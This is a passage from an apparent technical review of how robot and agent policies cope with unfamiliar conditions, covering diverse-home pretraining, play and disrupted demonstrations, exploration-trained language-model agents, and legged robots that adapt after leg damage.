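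The homes were new, but the training data included the same kinds of chores, from about 400 hours of similar robots working in around 100 other homes. These recordings made up 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks, and captioned or labelled pictures from the web.

To find out how much the variety of homes matters, the team trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Training in more locations would normally also mean more data, which would obscure the cause of any improvement. Black and colleagues therefore set the length of training so that every version saw the same number of distinct examples. In mock kitchens and bedrooms that none of the versions had seen, average performance on four chores generally rose with the number of locations.

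Shortcuts are a plausible explanation. Suppose a robot could learn the rule that the sink is always to the left of the cooker, when this is true in only 80% of homes. The rule would fit all of 3 randomly chosen homes 51% of the time and all of 12 homes only 7% of the time. With 104 homes, at least one would almost certainly contradict it. But a rule that holds in 99% of homes would still fit all 104 about 35% of the time. A robot that relied on it would work well in nearly all homes and fail, perhaps completely, in the few where the rule is false. By this reasoning, more varied training makes failures rarer but no less severe.

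The team's list of remaining problems partly fits this. In some homes the robot had persistent trouble, for instance with unfamiliar drawer handles or cabinets that were physically hard to open. Such trouble is at least easy to predict after the first day in a home. The robot also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away, which suggests that it did not detect that it was making no progress.

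Black and colleagues also trained a control version on data from the test homes themselves. It did about as well as the version trained in 104 other places, so after training in that many places, the robot did little or no worse in an unfamiliar home. They trained two more versions without data from other robots and the web, and both did significantly worse, even the one trained in the test homes. Leaving out this broader data did the most harm when the test homes were also missing from training.

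The broad data raised performance even in familiar homes and reduced the loss from moving to a new one, much as in Toyota's simulations. The evidence has similar limits. The study recorded only whether a home was in the training data, not how much it differed from the training homes, so there is no severity curve. The standard comparison used only 40 attempts per policy. The scores also give partial credit, so an average of 50% could mean that the robot moved half the dishes every time, which would be graceful degradation, or that it moved all of them in half its attempts and none in the rest, which would not.

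The kind of pretraining data also mattered. Removing the web data made no significant difference to the chores, but it clearly hurt the robot's ability to pick out kinds of objects that weren't in its robot data, such as a funnel or safety goggles. Removing the data from other robots hurt nearly everything. "Broad pretraining" is therefore too vague a description to predict much from. An engineer would want to know whether the data cover the particular change the robot will meet.

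### Predicting future images

World action models predict what the robot's cameras will show next as well as what to do. A policy that has learned how scenes evolve could in principle cope better with changes, such as a cup moving. The mid-task changes in *LIBERO-MAX* allow a rough test, since Zhang and colleagues ran eight vision-language-action models, five world action models and one hybrid through the same 8,000 pairs of runs. The figures below are averages of the published losses within each of the two main families.

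| Average loss in success (points) | Vision-language-action models | World action models |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 17.5 | 18.9 |
| Camera shift or sensor noise | 26.6 | 29.1 |
| Object or destination moves | 34.0 | 33.9 |
| Lighting, textures or clutter | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Obstacle in the path | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Predicting future images did not make failures rarer. Results differed much more within each family than between families. Losses from camera shift and noise ranged from 16.6 to 43.0 points among the vision-language-action models and from 13.3 to 49.7 points among the world action models. One world action model, DiT4DiT, accounts for the whole difference between the families in the top row, since the other four average 17.3 points. The three policies with the highest success after a change were vision-language-action models, and the next two were world action models.

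World action models may fail differently from the other policies, but the evidence is slight. Sensor noise was the worst change for only two of the fourteen policies, Fast-WAM and DiT4DiT, and both are world action models. Image noise may disrupt a model more if it has to predict whole images. But two policies picked at random from the fourteen would both be world action models about 11% of the time, and another world action model, HiMem-WAM, had the smallest loss of all from camera shift and noise.

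Both families can also be very sensitive to the details of a change. The benchmark includes two fixed settings for each type of change. π0.5's success differed by 35.6 points between the two camera shifts, and HiMem-WAM's by 36.4 points between the two ways of moving the destination. Two settings are too few to draw a curve, but an engineer who had tested only one would have predicted the result of the other poorly.

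As Zhang and colleagues say, these results don't isolate the effect of predicting images, because the policies also differ in size, training data and how they run. A cleaner test would be to train one policy twice on the same data, with and without the prediction task, and then test both versions under a single change that increases in steps.

### Whether pretraining makes failures easier to foresee

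None of these comparisons tested whether the policies could detect that they were failing. In Toyota's real-world trials, a person watched the robot and stopped it if it behaved dangerously or made no progress for a while. π0.5 sent its commands to the motors without any separate collision detection.

Pretraining lengthened the average warning that Lou and colleagues' LM-X gave before a failure, and it also improved the model's other estimates of its own performance. The rank correlation between its predicted and actual progress rose from 0.71 to 0.91. Its score for identifying actions with large errors rose from 0.49 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect, so it still missed many bad actions or flagged many good ones.

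A smaller experiment on five simulated tasks suggests that a policy succeeds more often if it learns to assess itself during pretraining rather than afterward. A version that learned only to act succeeded in 63.6% of attempts. Adding self-assessment after pretraining raised this to 72.8%, and including it in pretraining raised it to 79.6%. Since ordinary demonstrations show mostly successes, Lou and colleagues had to add failed attempts. A robot left to play with objects might produce some failed attempts itself.

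## Training through play and exploration

People who record demonstrations for a robot usually discard the failures. If the person steering the arm drops a block, they start again, so the policy is never trained on picking up a dropped block. When nobody has set a task, the person has no reason to start again. They pick up the block and carry on, so the recording includes both the mistake and the recovery.

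Play data are recordings of people using a robot to handle objects without a set task. The main argument for them is that they cover a wider range of situations than expert demonstrations do. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning Latent Plans from Play* that a robot that may have to reach any goal from any starting point needs training data that connect as many starting points and goals as possible. Expert demonstrations follow a few narrow paths, and once a small error takes the robot off a path, further errors compound. A robot trained on play is more likely to be in a situation that its training included after such an error.

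Supporters also cite how children learn. *Playful Interactions for Representation Learning* (Young, Pari and colleagues, 2021) calls play a fundamental method by which children learn skills. *Dexterity from Touch* (Guzey, Evans and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which infants of three to five months spontaneously explored new objects, and 15-month-olds moved around as much in a room without toys as in one with them. These studies show that infants explore without being asked to, but they don't show that exploring makes people good at recovering from mistakes. Even if it does, the same may not be true of a neural network.

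### Learning plans from unlabelled recordings

Lynch and colleagues recorded people using virtual-reality controls to steer a simulated arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. In one sequence, the operator picked up the block, pushed the door with it, dropped it in the cabinet and finally dropped it off the table.

To measure coverage, the researchers described the state of the block, door, drawer and buttons with 11 numbers, divided each number's range into ten parts and counted the combinations that occurred. In 90 minutes, play reached 4.2 times as many combinations as expert demonstrations of 18 tasks, and 14.4 times as many as random movements. People at play know that a drawer opens and can open it on purpose, while random movements seldom do so by chance.

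The training method, Play-LMP, takes a random stretch of recording about one second long and treats its last moment as the goal. Because the arm reached that goal in the recording, its movements are a correct example of how to get there, and nobody has to label anything.

There are often several ways to reach a goal, and averaging them may produce a movement that doesn't work at all. Play-LMP deals with this by training three networks together. One receives the whole stretch and compresses it into a short list of numbers, called a latent plan. Another receives only the start and the goal, and learns which plans are likely to connect them. The third is the policy, which receives the current state, the goal and a plan, and learns to reproduce the recorded movements. The quantity that training minimises is

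loss = error in the predicted movements + *β* × mismatch between the two networks' plans,

where the mismatch is zero if both networks give every plan the same probability, and *β* sets how much it counts. When the robot is in use, a person supplies a goal, the second network proposes a plan, and the policy follows it for about a second before drawing a new plan from the arm's current position.

A single Play-LMP policy succeeded in 85.5% of attempts across the 18 tasks. Eighteen specialists, each trained on 100 expert demonstrations of one task, averaged 70.3%. Both figures are for versions that received the exact positions of objects instead of camera images. The play policy had up to three hours of recordings, while the demonstrations totaled 90 minutes, but it still reached 71.8% with only 30 minutes of play. The comparison is a little unfair to the specialists because each had only about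 five minutes of relevant data. However, Play-LMP also outperformed a single policy trained on all the demonstrations together.

### A displaced start, and trying again

Lynch and colleagues also moved the arm's starting position by varying distances, up to 40 cm. Success fell quickly with distance for the policies trained on demonstrations and more slowly for those trained on play. A simpler play-trained policy without latent plans was also more robust than the demonstration-trained ones, so the robustness probably comes more from the data than from the plans.

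The result fits the argument, but the two kinds of policy did not face the same shift. The demonstrations began from a narrow range of positions, while play sessions had no resets, so the arm could be almost anywhere when a training stretch began. A displaced start was therefore unfamiliar to the specialists but fairly ordinary for the play policies. The play policies' robustness is useful whatever its source, but the test doesn't show that play prepares a robot for conditions that never came up during play. Demonstrations from scattered starting positions might have closed much of the gap. All the play and tests also took place at the same simulated desk, and Lynch and colleagues left open whether playing in a living room would prepare a robot for a kitchen.

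The evidence that play teaches a robot to retry is qualitative. In one example, the arm closed a sliding door on its third attempt. In another, it missed a block, knocked it over and then picked it up. Lynch and colleagues report that such behaviour did not emerge in policies trained only on demonstrations, but they don't count how often the play policies retried or how often retrying worked. The design of Play-LMP may also encourage retrying, because it draws a new plan every second, so the robot can try again straight after a failed attempt.

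### Play as pretraining for sight and touch

Play could also help a robot just by improving its vision. Young and colleagues gave four people a grabber stick with a camera attached and told them to walk around and do whatever they wanted. They recorded 110 minutes of video in 19 places, in which people played Jenga and often dropped things. The researchers trained a network on this video to produce similar internal features for frames a few moments apart. They then trained it further on 100 demonstrations of pushing or stacking, and measured how far its predicted movements were from those in 100 new demonstrations recorded in unfamiliar places.

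| Training before the task demonstrations | Error, pushing | Error, stacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095 | 0.137 |
| Play | 0.068 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.080 | 0.126 |
| ImageNet, then the other task | 0.085 | 0.128 |
| ImageNet, then play | 0.059 | 0.104 |

The fourth row is the control, which tests whether any extra robot-like video helps. Pretraining on stacking didn't visibly improve pushing, or the reverse, whereas pretraining on play did help. This is good evidence that the kind of pretraining data matters, but Young and colleagues don't say that they matched the amounts, and the play videos may have been more numerous or shown more places. They also ran no robot trials. They used earlier results with real robots to estimate that the errors in the last row correspond to success rates of roughly 60% for pushing and 29% for stacking. Such estimates are shaky because errors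 on recorded images don't show how much errors will compound when a robot is running.

Guzey and colleagues used a real robot, a four-fingered hand covered in touch sensors. They pretrained the network that processes touch on 2.5 hours of play, then gave the robot six demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as opening a bottle. It succeeded in 76% of attempts on average, compared with 48% when the touch network had trained only on the six demonstrations. Those demonstrations amount to less than ten minutes, so the network trained on play had at least 15 times as much data. On the two tasks where the researchers varied the amount of play, 20 minutes was enough to beat the network trained only on demonstrations.

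In a smaller test, they added failed demonstrations to the touch network's task data for unstacking bowls, and success stayed at 30%. This is slight evidence against the idea that failures are valuable in themselves. But the hand still copied its movements from six successful demonstrations, so it had no way to learn recovery movements from the failures.

### Robots that play without a person

Most of these recordings still needed a human operator. In *Tether*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm collect its own data for 26 hours. The arm started with ten demonstrations per task and adjusted the recorded movements to the objects' current positions. A vision-language model chose the next task and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. People stepped in five times, for about a minute in total. The arm produced more than 1,000 successful recordings from about 1,900 attempts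 (inferred from the published percentages). Policies trained on these recordings improved as the arm collected more, and became competitive with policies trained on human demonstrations.

Tether keeps some of the benefit of play even though it discards failed attempts before training. Nobody resets the scene between tasks, so a successful attempt may start from the mess that a failed one left behind.

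In *PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026), a few minutes of human play were enough to start hours of autonomous play, from which the robot learned to predict the results of its actions. On real hardware, it achieved about the same success as reinforcement learning while using 490 times less interaction data. But neither project set out to test whether play makes failures more gradual.

### Disrupting the person at the controls

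*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of coverage against quantity. One person steered a robot through a task while another kept undoing the work, for example by taking a packed item back out of its box or rejoining two LEGO bricks. The operator had to continue without a reset. In simulation, a program made the disruptions. This method yields many recordings of people recovering from setbacks, though it isn't free play, because the operator always had a task.

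The researchers measured coverage by counting each object's distinct moves from one place to another in the recordings. In simulated packing, ordinary and disrupted demonstrations both showed a cracker box on the table and in each of three trays. Of the 12 possible moves among these four places, the ordinary demonstrations contained three and the disrupted ones seven. Across all objects, in equal recording time, the ordinary demonstrations contained 54 distinct moves and the disrupted ones 85.

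Kshitiz and colleagues then trained copies of π0.5, the policy that cleaned unfamiliar homes, on one kind of demonstration or the other. These are the success rates on 12 simulated packing tasks that were absent from this training:

| Hours of recordings | Ordinary demonstrations | Disrupted demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 16.5% | 6.0% |
| 1.3 | 26.8% | 43.2% |
| 2.6 | 46.5% | 60.3% |
| 5.2 | 58.7% | 69.3% |

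With 1.3 hours of data or more, disrupted demonstrations were clearly better than ordinary ones, and about half as many hours of them gave the same success rate. With very little data they were worse, perhaps because time spent on recoveries leaves fewer examples of the task going well. On real robots, with roughly equal hours of each kind, the policies trained on disrupted demonstrations completed 60 of 100 attempts across five tasks, including folding trousers and taking LEGO apart, while those trained on ordinary demonstrations completed 19.

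However, disrupted sessions take more labour per hour of recording, because each real one needed two people. If the simulated result carries over and half the recording time is enough, the total labour would be about the same. Each simulated policy also came from a single training run, so luck may explain some of the difference, but probably not much of it, given its size.

The study also complicates the claim about retrying. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations retried, but in the same way. In one run it closed its gripper 23 times near a tin of tuna without ever lifting it. From the same starting scene, the policy with disrupted training picked up the tin with its left gripper, passed it to the right and packed it. Counting retries would have favoured the policy that failed. A better measure is whether extra time leads to success. With the largest amount of data, 12.0% of the simulated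 runs still unfinished after four minutes succeeded by six minutes with disrupted training, compared with 4.6% with ordinary training.

General knowledge did not make up for missing movement skills. Kshitiz and colleagues let GPT-6.2 Astra control the arms directly in the LEGO task, with no task-specific training. It planned sensibly and retried after failures but completed the task in only one of nine runs, which took 88 minutes.

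### Language-model agents that explore first

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested exploration in software agents. One test environment was ALFWorld, a simulated household in which a language model does chores by typing commands such as "open drawer 1". In task-only reinforcement learning, the agent gets a reward of 1 for a finished chore and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues replaced one in every six practice runs with a run that had no chore. In these runs, the reward was the share of items the agent discovered from a hidden checklist of rooms, objects and possible actions.

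They varied the mixture while keeping the total amount of training the same. These are the results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, when it went straight to the chore:

| Chore runs to exploration runs | Chores completed |
|---|---|
| Chores only | 84.6% |
| 10 to 1 | 87.9% |
| 5 to 1 | 90.5% |
| 3 to 1 | 86.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 82.7% |
| 1 to 10 | 60.9% |
| Exploration only | 49.7% |

Some exploration was better than none, even though it left less time to practise chores, but too much was harmful. The agent could also explore a house and take notes before learning what its chore was, then use those notes during the chore. This raised success to 92.7% for the agent trained on the 5-to-1 mixture, but it didn't help the agent trained only on chores, which succeeded 84.3% of the time.

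Ye and colleagues then altered the households in three ways, with 274 test cases for each. They moved objects, changed what an action required (a container that was normally open might start closed), or added distracting objects similar to the right one. The task-only agent's success rate fell substantially. Agents trained with exploration declined less, and those that also explored first succeeded most often and declined least. These results roughly fit the exploration argument. But the researchers tested each alteration at only one strength, so the results don't show whether the decline was gradual.

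The agents also behaved differently when they failed. In failed runs, the task-only agent had a repeated-action rate of 63.4%, compared with 24.9% for the agent trained with exploration. The task-only agent's rate of recovery from errors was 0.0%, compared with 20.1% for the other agent. One task-only agent ended its run by trying five times in a row to cool a mug with a fridge it wasn't standing next to. These figures quantify what Lynch and colleagues could only illustrate, but they cover only failed runs, and the two agents may have failed at different chores.

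Brief exploration can hurt performance. When an explorer had only ten steps and passed its notes to a second model, that model completed fewer chores than it did without notes, whichever training the explorer had received. Ye and colleagues attribute this to noise from insufficient exploration. A plausible example is a note that lists two drawers but omits the one with the mug, which could send the second model to the wrong place.

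Models may learn to explore without being trained specifically for it. Task-only training cut Qwen3-4B's average coverage of the checklists from 28.5% to 18.8%. But Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from November 2025, covered 89.5% without any training by Ye and colleagues, and its notes raised the other model's success by 8.6 points on average. Anthropic has not published how its training produced this.

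### Exploration, coverage or more data

More data can't explain the results of the two most recent comparisons, because Kshitiz and colleagues used roughly equal hours of recordings and Ye and colleagues kept the training budget equal. It could explain a good part of the gain from play in Guzey and colleagues' main comparison, and some of the gain in Young and colleagues'. Lynch and colleagues didn't match the amount of data in their main comparison either, but their 30-minute result makes quantity an unlikely explanation.

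For robots, the evidence supports wide coverage of useful movements more strongly than exploration itself. The operators in the disrupted sessions were never exploring, yet their recordings helped a great deal. Random movement, which is a kind of exploration, produced the least coverage in Lynch and colleagues' measurements. Kshitiz and colleagues also tested PostBC, a method that makes a policy's actions more varied without new recordings. It succeeded in 64.0% of attempts on the 12 held-out tasks, against 62.7% for ordinary training and 79.2% for training on the full set of disrupted demonstrations. Variety alone did very little, and the robot needed examples of how to recover from an awkward situation and continue the task.

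The language-model agents did explore, but their reward may have helped by giving them extra information about the household. A chore run earns only a pass or fail, whereas an exploration run earns a graded score based on the game's own list of what exists. Nobody has such a list for a real kitchen. Giving a similar graded score for partial progress on chores would show how much of the gain depends on exploring.

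Training also can't cover every failure in practice, because some, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone. The disruptions that Kshitiz and colleagues used were all reversible. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) propose training a safety policy in simulation and letting it take over whenever exploration becomes too risky. In tests with a simulated drone and a balancing pole, this kept mistakes to a minimum while the agent still explored widely. An agent protected this way learns about near misses but seldom about what follows a crash. That is clearly the right tradeoff for a driverless car, because letting it explore freely around road crews would endanger them.

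### Success and predictability can move apart

None of these studies measured how well anyone could forecast the failures. Kshitiz and colleagues publish the success rate, *p*, for each simulated task, so the expected squared error can be roughly calculated as *p*(1 − *p*), as in the fog example. The policy trained on disrupted demonstrations mostly succeeded, and its error averages 0.07 over the 12 held-out tasks, compared with 0.14 for the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations.

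On the eight tasks that were part of training, the error instead rises from 0.08 to 0.10. The ordinary policy failed all 50 attempts at three of the longest tasks, so its failures there were very easy to predict. The other policy completed those tasks in 4% to 18% of attempts. On a fourth task, it succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 10% for the ordinary policy, so the outcome of a single run was almost as hard to predict as a coin toss. An operator would probably still prefer the more capable policy, but would have to watch it more closely on that task. The calculation also assumes that somebody has already run each task 50 times, so it can't show whether either kind of training makes failures easier to predict in untested situations.

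## Legged robots that adapt to damage

Play gives a robot arm practice at getting out of awkward situations with objects. A walking robot can get similar practice with its own body by trying many ways of walking before anything goes wrong. According to the embodiment argument, a system that has learned what its body can do has alternatives when part of that body fails. A robot with only one gait has nothing else to try when a motor burns out. A dog that loses a leg usually learns to walk on three, although nobody prepared it for that injury.

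If the argument is right, a severity curve should show a robot with many gaits slowing gradually as it loses one leg and then another, and a robot with one gait nearly stopping after the first loss.

### A map of 13,000 gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested the idea on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Each of its gaits has 36 parameters, including how far and when each joint swings. A damaged robot can't search through all the combinations, so the researchers did most of the searching beforehand, in a simulation of the intact robot.

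A gait's type is the share of time that each leg touches the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With six legs, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types. An algorithm called MAP-Elites searched for the fastest gait of each type. It began with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly copied a stored gait, changed some of its 36 numbers at random and simulated the result. It added the new gait to the map if the map had no gait of that type or only a slower one. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits.

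An ordinary search for the fastest gait would have discarded nearly all of these gaits. A gait that hardly uses the middle left leg is a poor choice for an intact robot, but it may be the best available when that leg breaks.

The speeds on the map come from an intact robot, so after damage many of them are wrong. The robot corrects them by trying a gait for five seconds, measuring its speed with an onboard camera, and revising the expected speeds of that gait and similar ones. The revision uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts unknown values from measurements nearby. After one test, the expected speed of any gait becomes

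simulated speed + *w* × (measured speed of the tested gait − its simulated speed).

The weight *w* is about 1 for the tested gait and shrinks towards 0 for less similar gaits. Apart from a tiny allowance for measurement noise, *w* = (1 + *a* + *a*²/3)*e*^(−*a*), where *a* = √5 × *d*/0.4 and *d* is the distance between the two gaits on the map. After several tests, the method combines all the errors and allows for overlap between them.

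The robot next tries the gait with the highest sum of predicted speed and a small bonus for uncertainty. It stops testing gaits once one it has tried reaches at least 90% of the highest speed predicted for any gait on the map.

Suppose the middle left leg breaks off and the map holds just four gaits, which differ only in how long that leg should touch the ground. Using the study's settings, the expected speeds in metres per second change like this:

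| Time the broken leg should touch the ground | Simulated speed | After testing the 75% gait | After testing the 0% gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0% | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The robot starts with the 75% gait because it has the highest simulated speed, but it walks at only 0.08, an error of −0.30. The 50% gait is 0.25 away on the map, which makes *w* about 0.75, so its expected speed drops by 0.23. The other two gaits have weights of 0.39 and 0.17, so their expected speeds drop by 0.12 and 0.05. The gait that never uses the broken leg was originally the slowest but now has the highest expected speed. The robot tries it and walks at 0.24. No other gait now has a higher expected speed, so the search ends after two tests, without the robot trying the 50% gait.

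### Speed after losing one leg or two

Cully and colleagues ran 40 experiments on the real robot in each of six conditions. For comparison, they also ran a standard hand-designed gait. These are the speeds in metres per second, with medians for the adapted robot:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
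| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed eight tests and 66 seconds to settle on a gait. About one recovery in twenty took longer than 134 seconds.

The adapted robot's speed was 0.32 with no legs missing, 0.21 with one missing and 0.17 with two missing. The hand-designed gait's speed fell from 0.24 to almost nothing when one leg was missing. This result is close to what the embodiment argument predicts and is one of the clearest cases of graceful degradation in a real robot, although the adapted robot lost nearly half its speed with two legs missing.

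A fixed gait is a weak baseline because it can't change. The researchers' simulations give better evidence of why the method works. After 17 tests on robots with one leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 m/s. Picking gaits from the map at random and keeping the best one reached 0.21 m/s. A similar search without the map, over all 36 numbers, reached 0.04 m/s. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a set of good and varied gaits, and choosing the tests carefully added a smaller amount.

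The map of stored behaviours also limits which kinds of damage a robot can recover from. Cully and colleagues tested an eight-joint arm with 14 kinds of damage, such as a joint stuck at 45 degrees. The arm had to bring its gripper to within 5 cm of the centre of a bin. It always managed this with 12 kinds of damage, but with the other two it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the postures it needed weren't on the map. Engineers could look for such gaps before deployment by simulating every kind of damage they can think of, which would let them predict some failures to recover.

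A gait that works in a test of a few seconds may still veer off or topple the robot later, and each test leaves the robot in a different position for the next one. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, studied these problems with a simulated six-legged robot that chose among 24 variations on its best gait from before the damage. Kim's method predicts how well each gait will work if the robot keeps using it. With this method, the robot's final gait scored 0.106 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1 than with a search modelled on Cully and colleagues' method, and the share of runs that ended in very poor walking was 27.8 percentage points lower.

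The gains over not adapting at all were smaller, at 0.086 and 17.6 points, which implies that the older kind of search left the robot slightly worse off than keeping its default gait would have. This is more a warning about trial and error with a poor stock of gaits than a judgment of the 2014 robot, which had 13,000 varied gaits rather than 24 similar ones. Kim's comparison search also isn't an exact copy of the 2014 method. Even with Kim's method, scores stayed low after a leg broke or came off.

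### Robots that grew legs

Cully and colleagues' robot learned about a single body. Bongard (2011), in *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, studied whether letting the body grow during training helps. The simulated robots had four or six legs in their final form and had to reach a light 20 metres away. An evolutionary algorithm developed the neural networks that controlled them. It started with 400 random networks, then repeatedly discarded those that did badly and made altered copies of the rest.

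In the growth condition, robots at first started each run as legless bodies that wriggled like eels, and they grew legs as they moved. Once a network had steered a robot to the light, the next stage began, in which the legs finished growing two-thirds of the way through the run. In the stage after that, they finished a third of the way through, and in the last stage the robot had full legs from the start. Every condition in the study ended with this legged body, so the final task was the same for all.

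Bongard ran 5,000 trials, 100 for each combination of two robots, five light positions and five training conditions. Robots that grew legs learned faster than robots that had legs throughout. The difference was significant at all five light positions for the six-legged robot, but only at the hardest position for the four-legged robot.

The other conditions help explain why. In one, the robots kept the same body throughout each run but went from legless to legged between stages. They took longer to learn than robots that had legs from the start. Each new stage suddenly changed how the sensors responded to movement, and the networks had to learn the task almost from scratch. When the legs grew during the run, a network had already controlled every intermediate body before the next stage began. In another condition, the robots had legs throughout but gradually rose from a sprawl to an upright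 stance. The six-legged robot learned more slowly this way than when it grew its legs, probably because it had to coordinate its spine and all its legs from the beginning.

Bongard also tried different orders of growth. A schedule in which later stages began with partly grown legs worked well, as long as the robots in the first stage went all the way from legless to legged. A schedule that started with only legless robots was slower. The benefit therefore seems to depend on covering the whole range of bodies early. No condition used the same bodies in a random order or made the legs shrink, so the experiment doesn't show that growing legs is better than other ways of varying the body.

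To test robustness, Bongard ran each successful network another 100 times while small random disturbances acted on the robot. Networks from the growth condition lost less of their performance. Bongard attributes this to the wide range of relationships between movement and sensation they had already coped with. But none of the disturbances damaged the body, and all were slight and of the same strength, so the test doesn't show how performance changes as disturbances become more severe.

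A later experiment did change the body after training. *An Experiment in Morphological Development for Learning ANN Based Controllers* (2020) reports that a four-legged robot learned to walk better if its limbs grew at the right rate. When the researchers then altered its body, its performance fell by as much as that of a robot that had never grown, but it still walked better because it had started from a higher level. Growth doesn't always improve learning, however. *Some Experiments on the influence of Problem Hardness in Morphological Development* (2020) notes that it has helped in some studies and hindered learning in others.

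### One controller for 100,000 bodies

If variety is what matters, a simulator can supply far more of it than growth does. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one controller on about 100,000 computer-generated robots. The robots had two or four legs, with or without wheels, and widely varying joints, masses and motors.

LocoFormer receives no description of the body it controls. It has to infer what it needs from the results of its own commands, using a memory of up to about 18 seconds that can include earlier falls. The network itself doesn't change after training, but its behavior adapts because its recent history is part of its input.

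Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten robots it had not been trained on, with 1,000 rough-terrain settings for each. The score measures progress towards a goal from 0 to 1. The right-hand column covers TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, which was the hardest for LocoFormer at first.

| Controller | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, straight away | 0.96 | 0.87 |
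| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Given a description of the body, short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Same training as LocoFormer, older network design | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 | 1.00 |

LocoFormer almost matched specialists on their own robots, but training it took about 500 times as much computing as training a specialist. The fourth row shows that training on many bodies isn't enough if the network can't make good use of its history.

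Liu and colleagues tested their controller, LocoFormer, on a real four-legged robot by locking one knee while it was walking. The robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight back, and was walking on the other three legs after two or three seconds, although none of the robots used in training had three legs. With its lower legs cut off, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds (a caption in the paper gives tens of seconds) before it began to swing its thighs widely enough to move forward. Skild AI, the company that developed LocoFormer, reports that the robot flips over when it uses a controller trained only for that robot. A two-legged robot with no ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

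These are demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues give no success rates for them. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026), which sets out a test for damaged soft robots, argues that a convincing recovery result must include the failed trials. Without them, readers can't tell whether a robot with a locked knee recovers nearly every time or one time in three.

LocoFormer also weakens the strict form of the embodiment argument. It recovered on robots it had never controlled in training, so it can't have relied on long experience of one body. It had learned from other bodies how to find out quickly what a new one can do, which looks more like very broad pretraining with a good memory.

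### Success rates on real robots

Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) report success rates on hardware in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*. Their system uses the last 0.4 seconds of movement to estimate how far each joint can turn and how heavy the trunk is, and a walking policy adjusts to those estimates. They restricted the front right leg of a real four-legged robot or put battery packs on its back, and ran ten trials of each change.

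| Change | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 20% | 80% |
| Leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg added | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg added | 0% | 50% |

Adaptation clearly helped: the robot succeeded in 23 of 40 trials with it and 5 of 40 without it. Whether the robot degrades gracefully is less clear. Its success rate fell by 50 percentage points as the leg's range shrank from 30% to 10%, but with ten trials at each range, a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the true rates were equal. The robot also failed half of its trials with a 5 kg load, although the paper's abstract describes its walking under that load as stable.

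The trials were also easy in some ways. They took place on flat ground, the robot walked no more than a few metres, and the training had included both kinds of change. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes a policy for a 68 kg robot whose motors suddenly lose power, and the policy's real-world tests were also on flat ground.

One advantage of Li and colleagues' design is that engineers can read its estimates. An estimate that a leg has 30% of its normal range also serves as a fault report, and it arrives within half a second. The researchers didn't test the system as an alarm, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

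In *PolyMorph*, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran longer trials outdoors, on a 50-metre route with slopes, steps and uneven ground. They used one policy for robots with different numbers of working legs. It completed all 20 trials on four legs, all 20 on three and 9 of 10 on two. With a three-legged arrangement that was absent from training, it completed 7 of 10. In all three failures with that arrangement, the robot didn't lift a foot high enough and caught it on a branch or a raised edge. It generally recovered from slips. An operator who knew this could keep the robot away from undergrowth.

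But PolyMorph's policy needs engineers to supply a description of the robot's joints, masses and connections. If a leg broke halfway along the route, somebody would have to update the description, or another system would have to detect the damage. Oh and colleagues also say that the policy is reliable only within the range of bodies covered by training.

Preparing a robot for known damage may conflict with preparing it for unknown damage. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) compares two kinds of controller on a simulated four-legged robot with one shortened leg. A standard policy did better with short legs seen in training, but a network that keeps adjusting its own connections while it runs did better with new ones.

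### When the task changes and the body doesn't

All these walking robots have the same goal before and after the damage, and their speed or balance shows almost at once whether a movement works. The main objection to the embodiment argument is that many serious failures offer no such signal. Nothing suggests that the brakes or steering of Waymo's cars had failed when they drove between the cones, and the cars could have stopped. Having more manoeuvres to choose from would not have helped unless the software had also classed driving through a closed lane as a mistake.

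Adapting could even cause more harm. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian finally stopped because its software treated a spinning wheel as a fault. A controller trained to keep moving despite extra weight and resistance might have compensated and driven on. That is speculation about cars, but LocoFormer does adjust its gait to carry added weight, and it cannot use its motors to identify what it is carrying.

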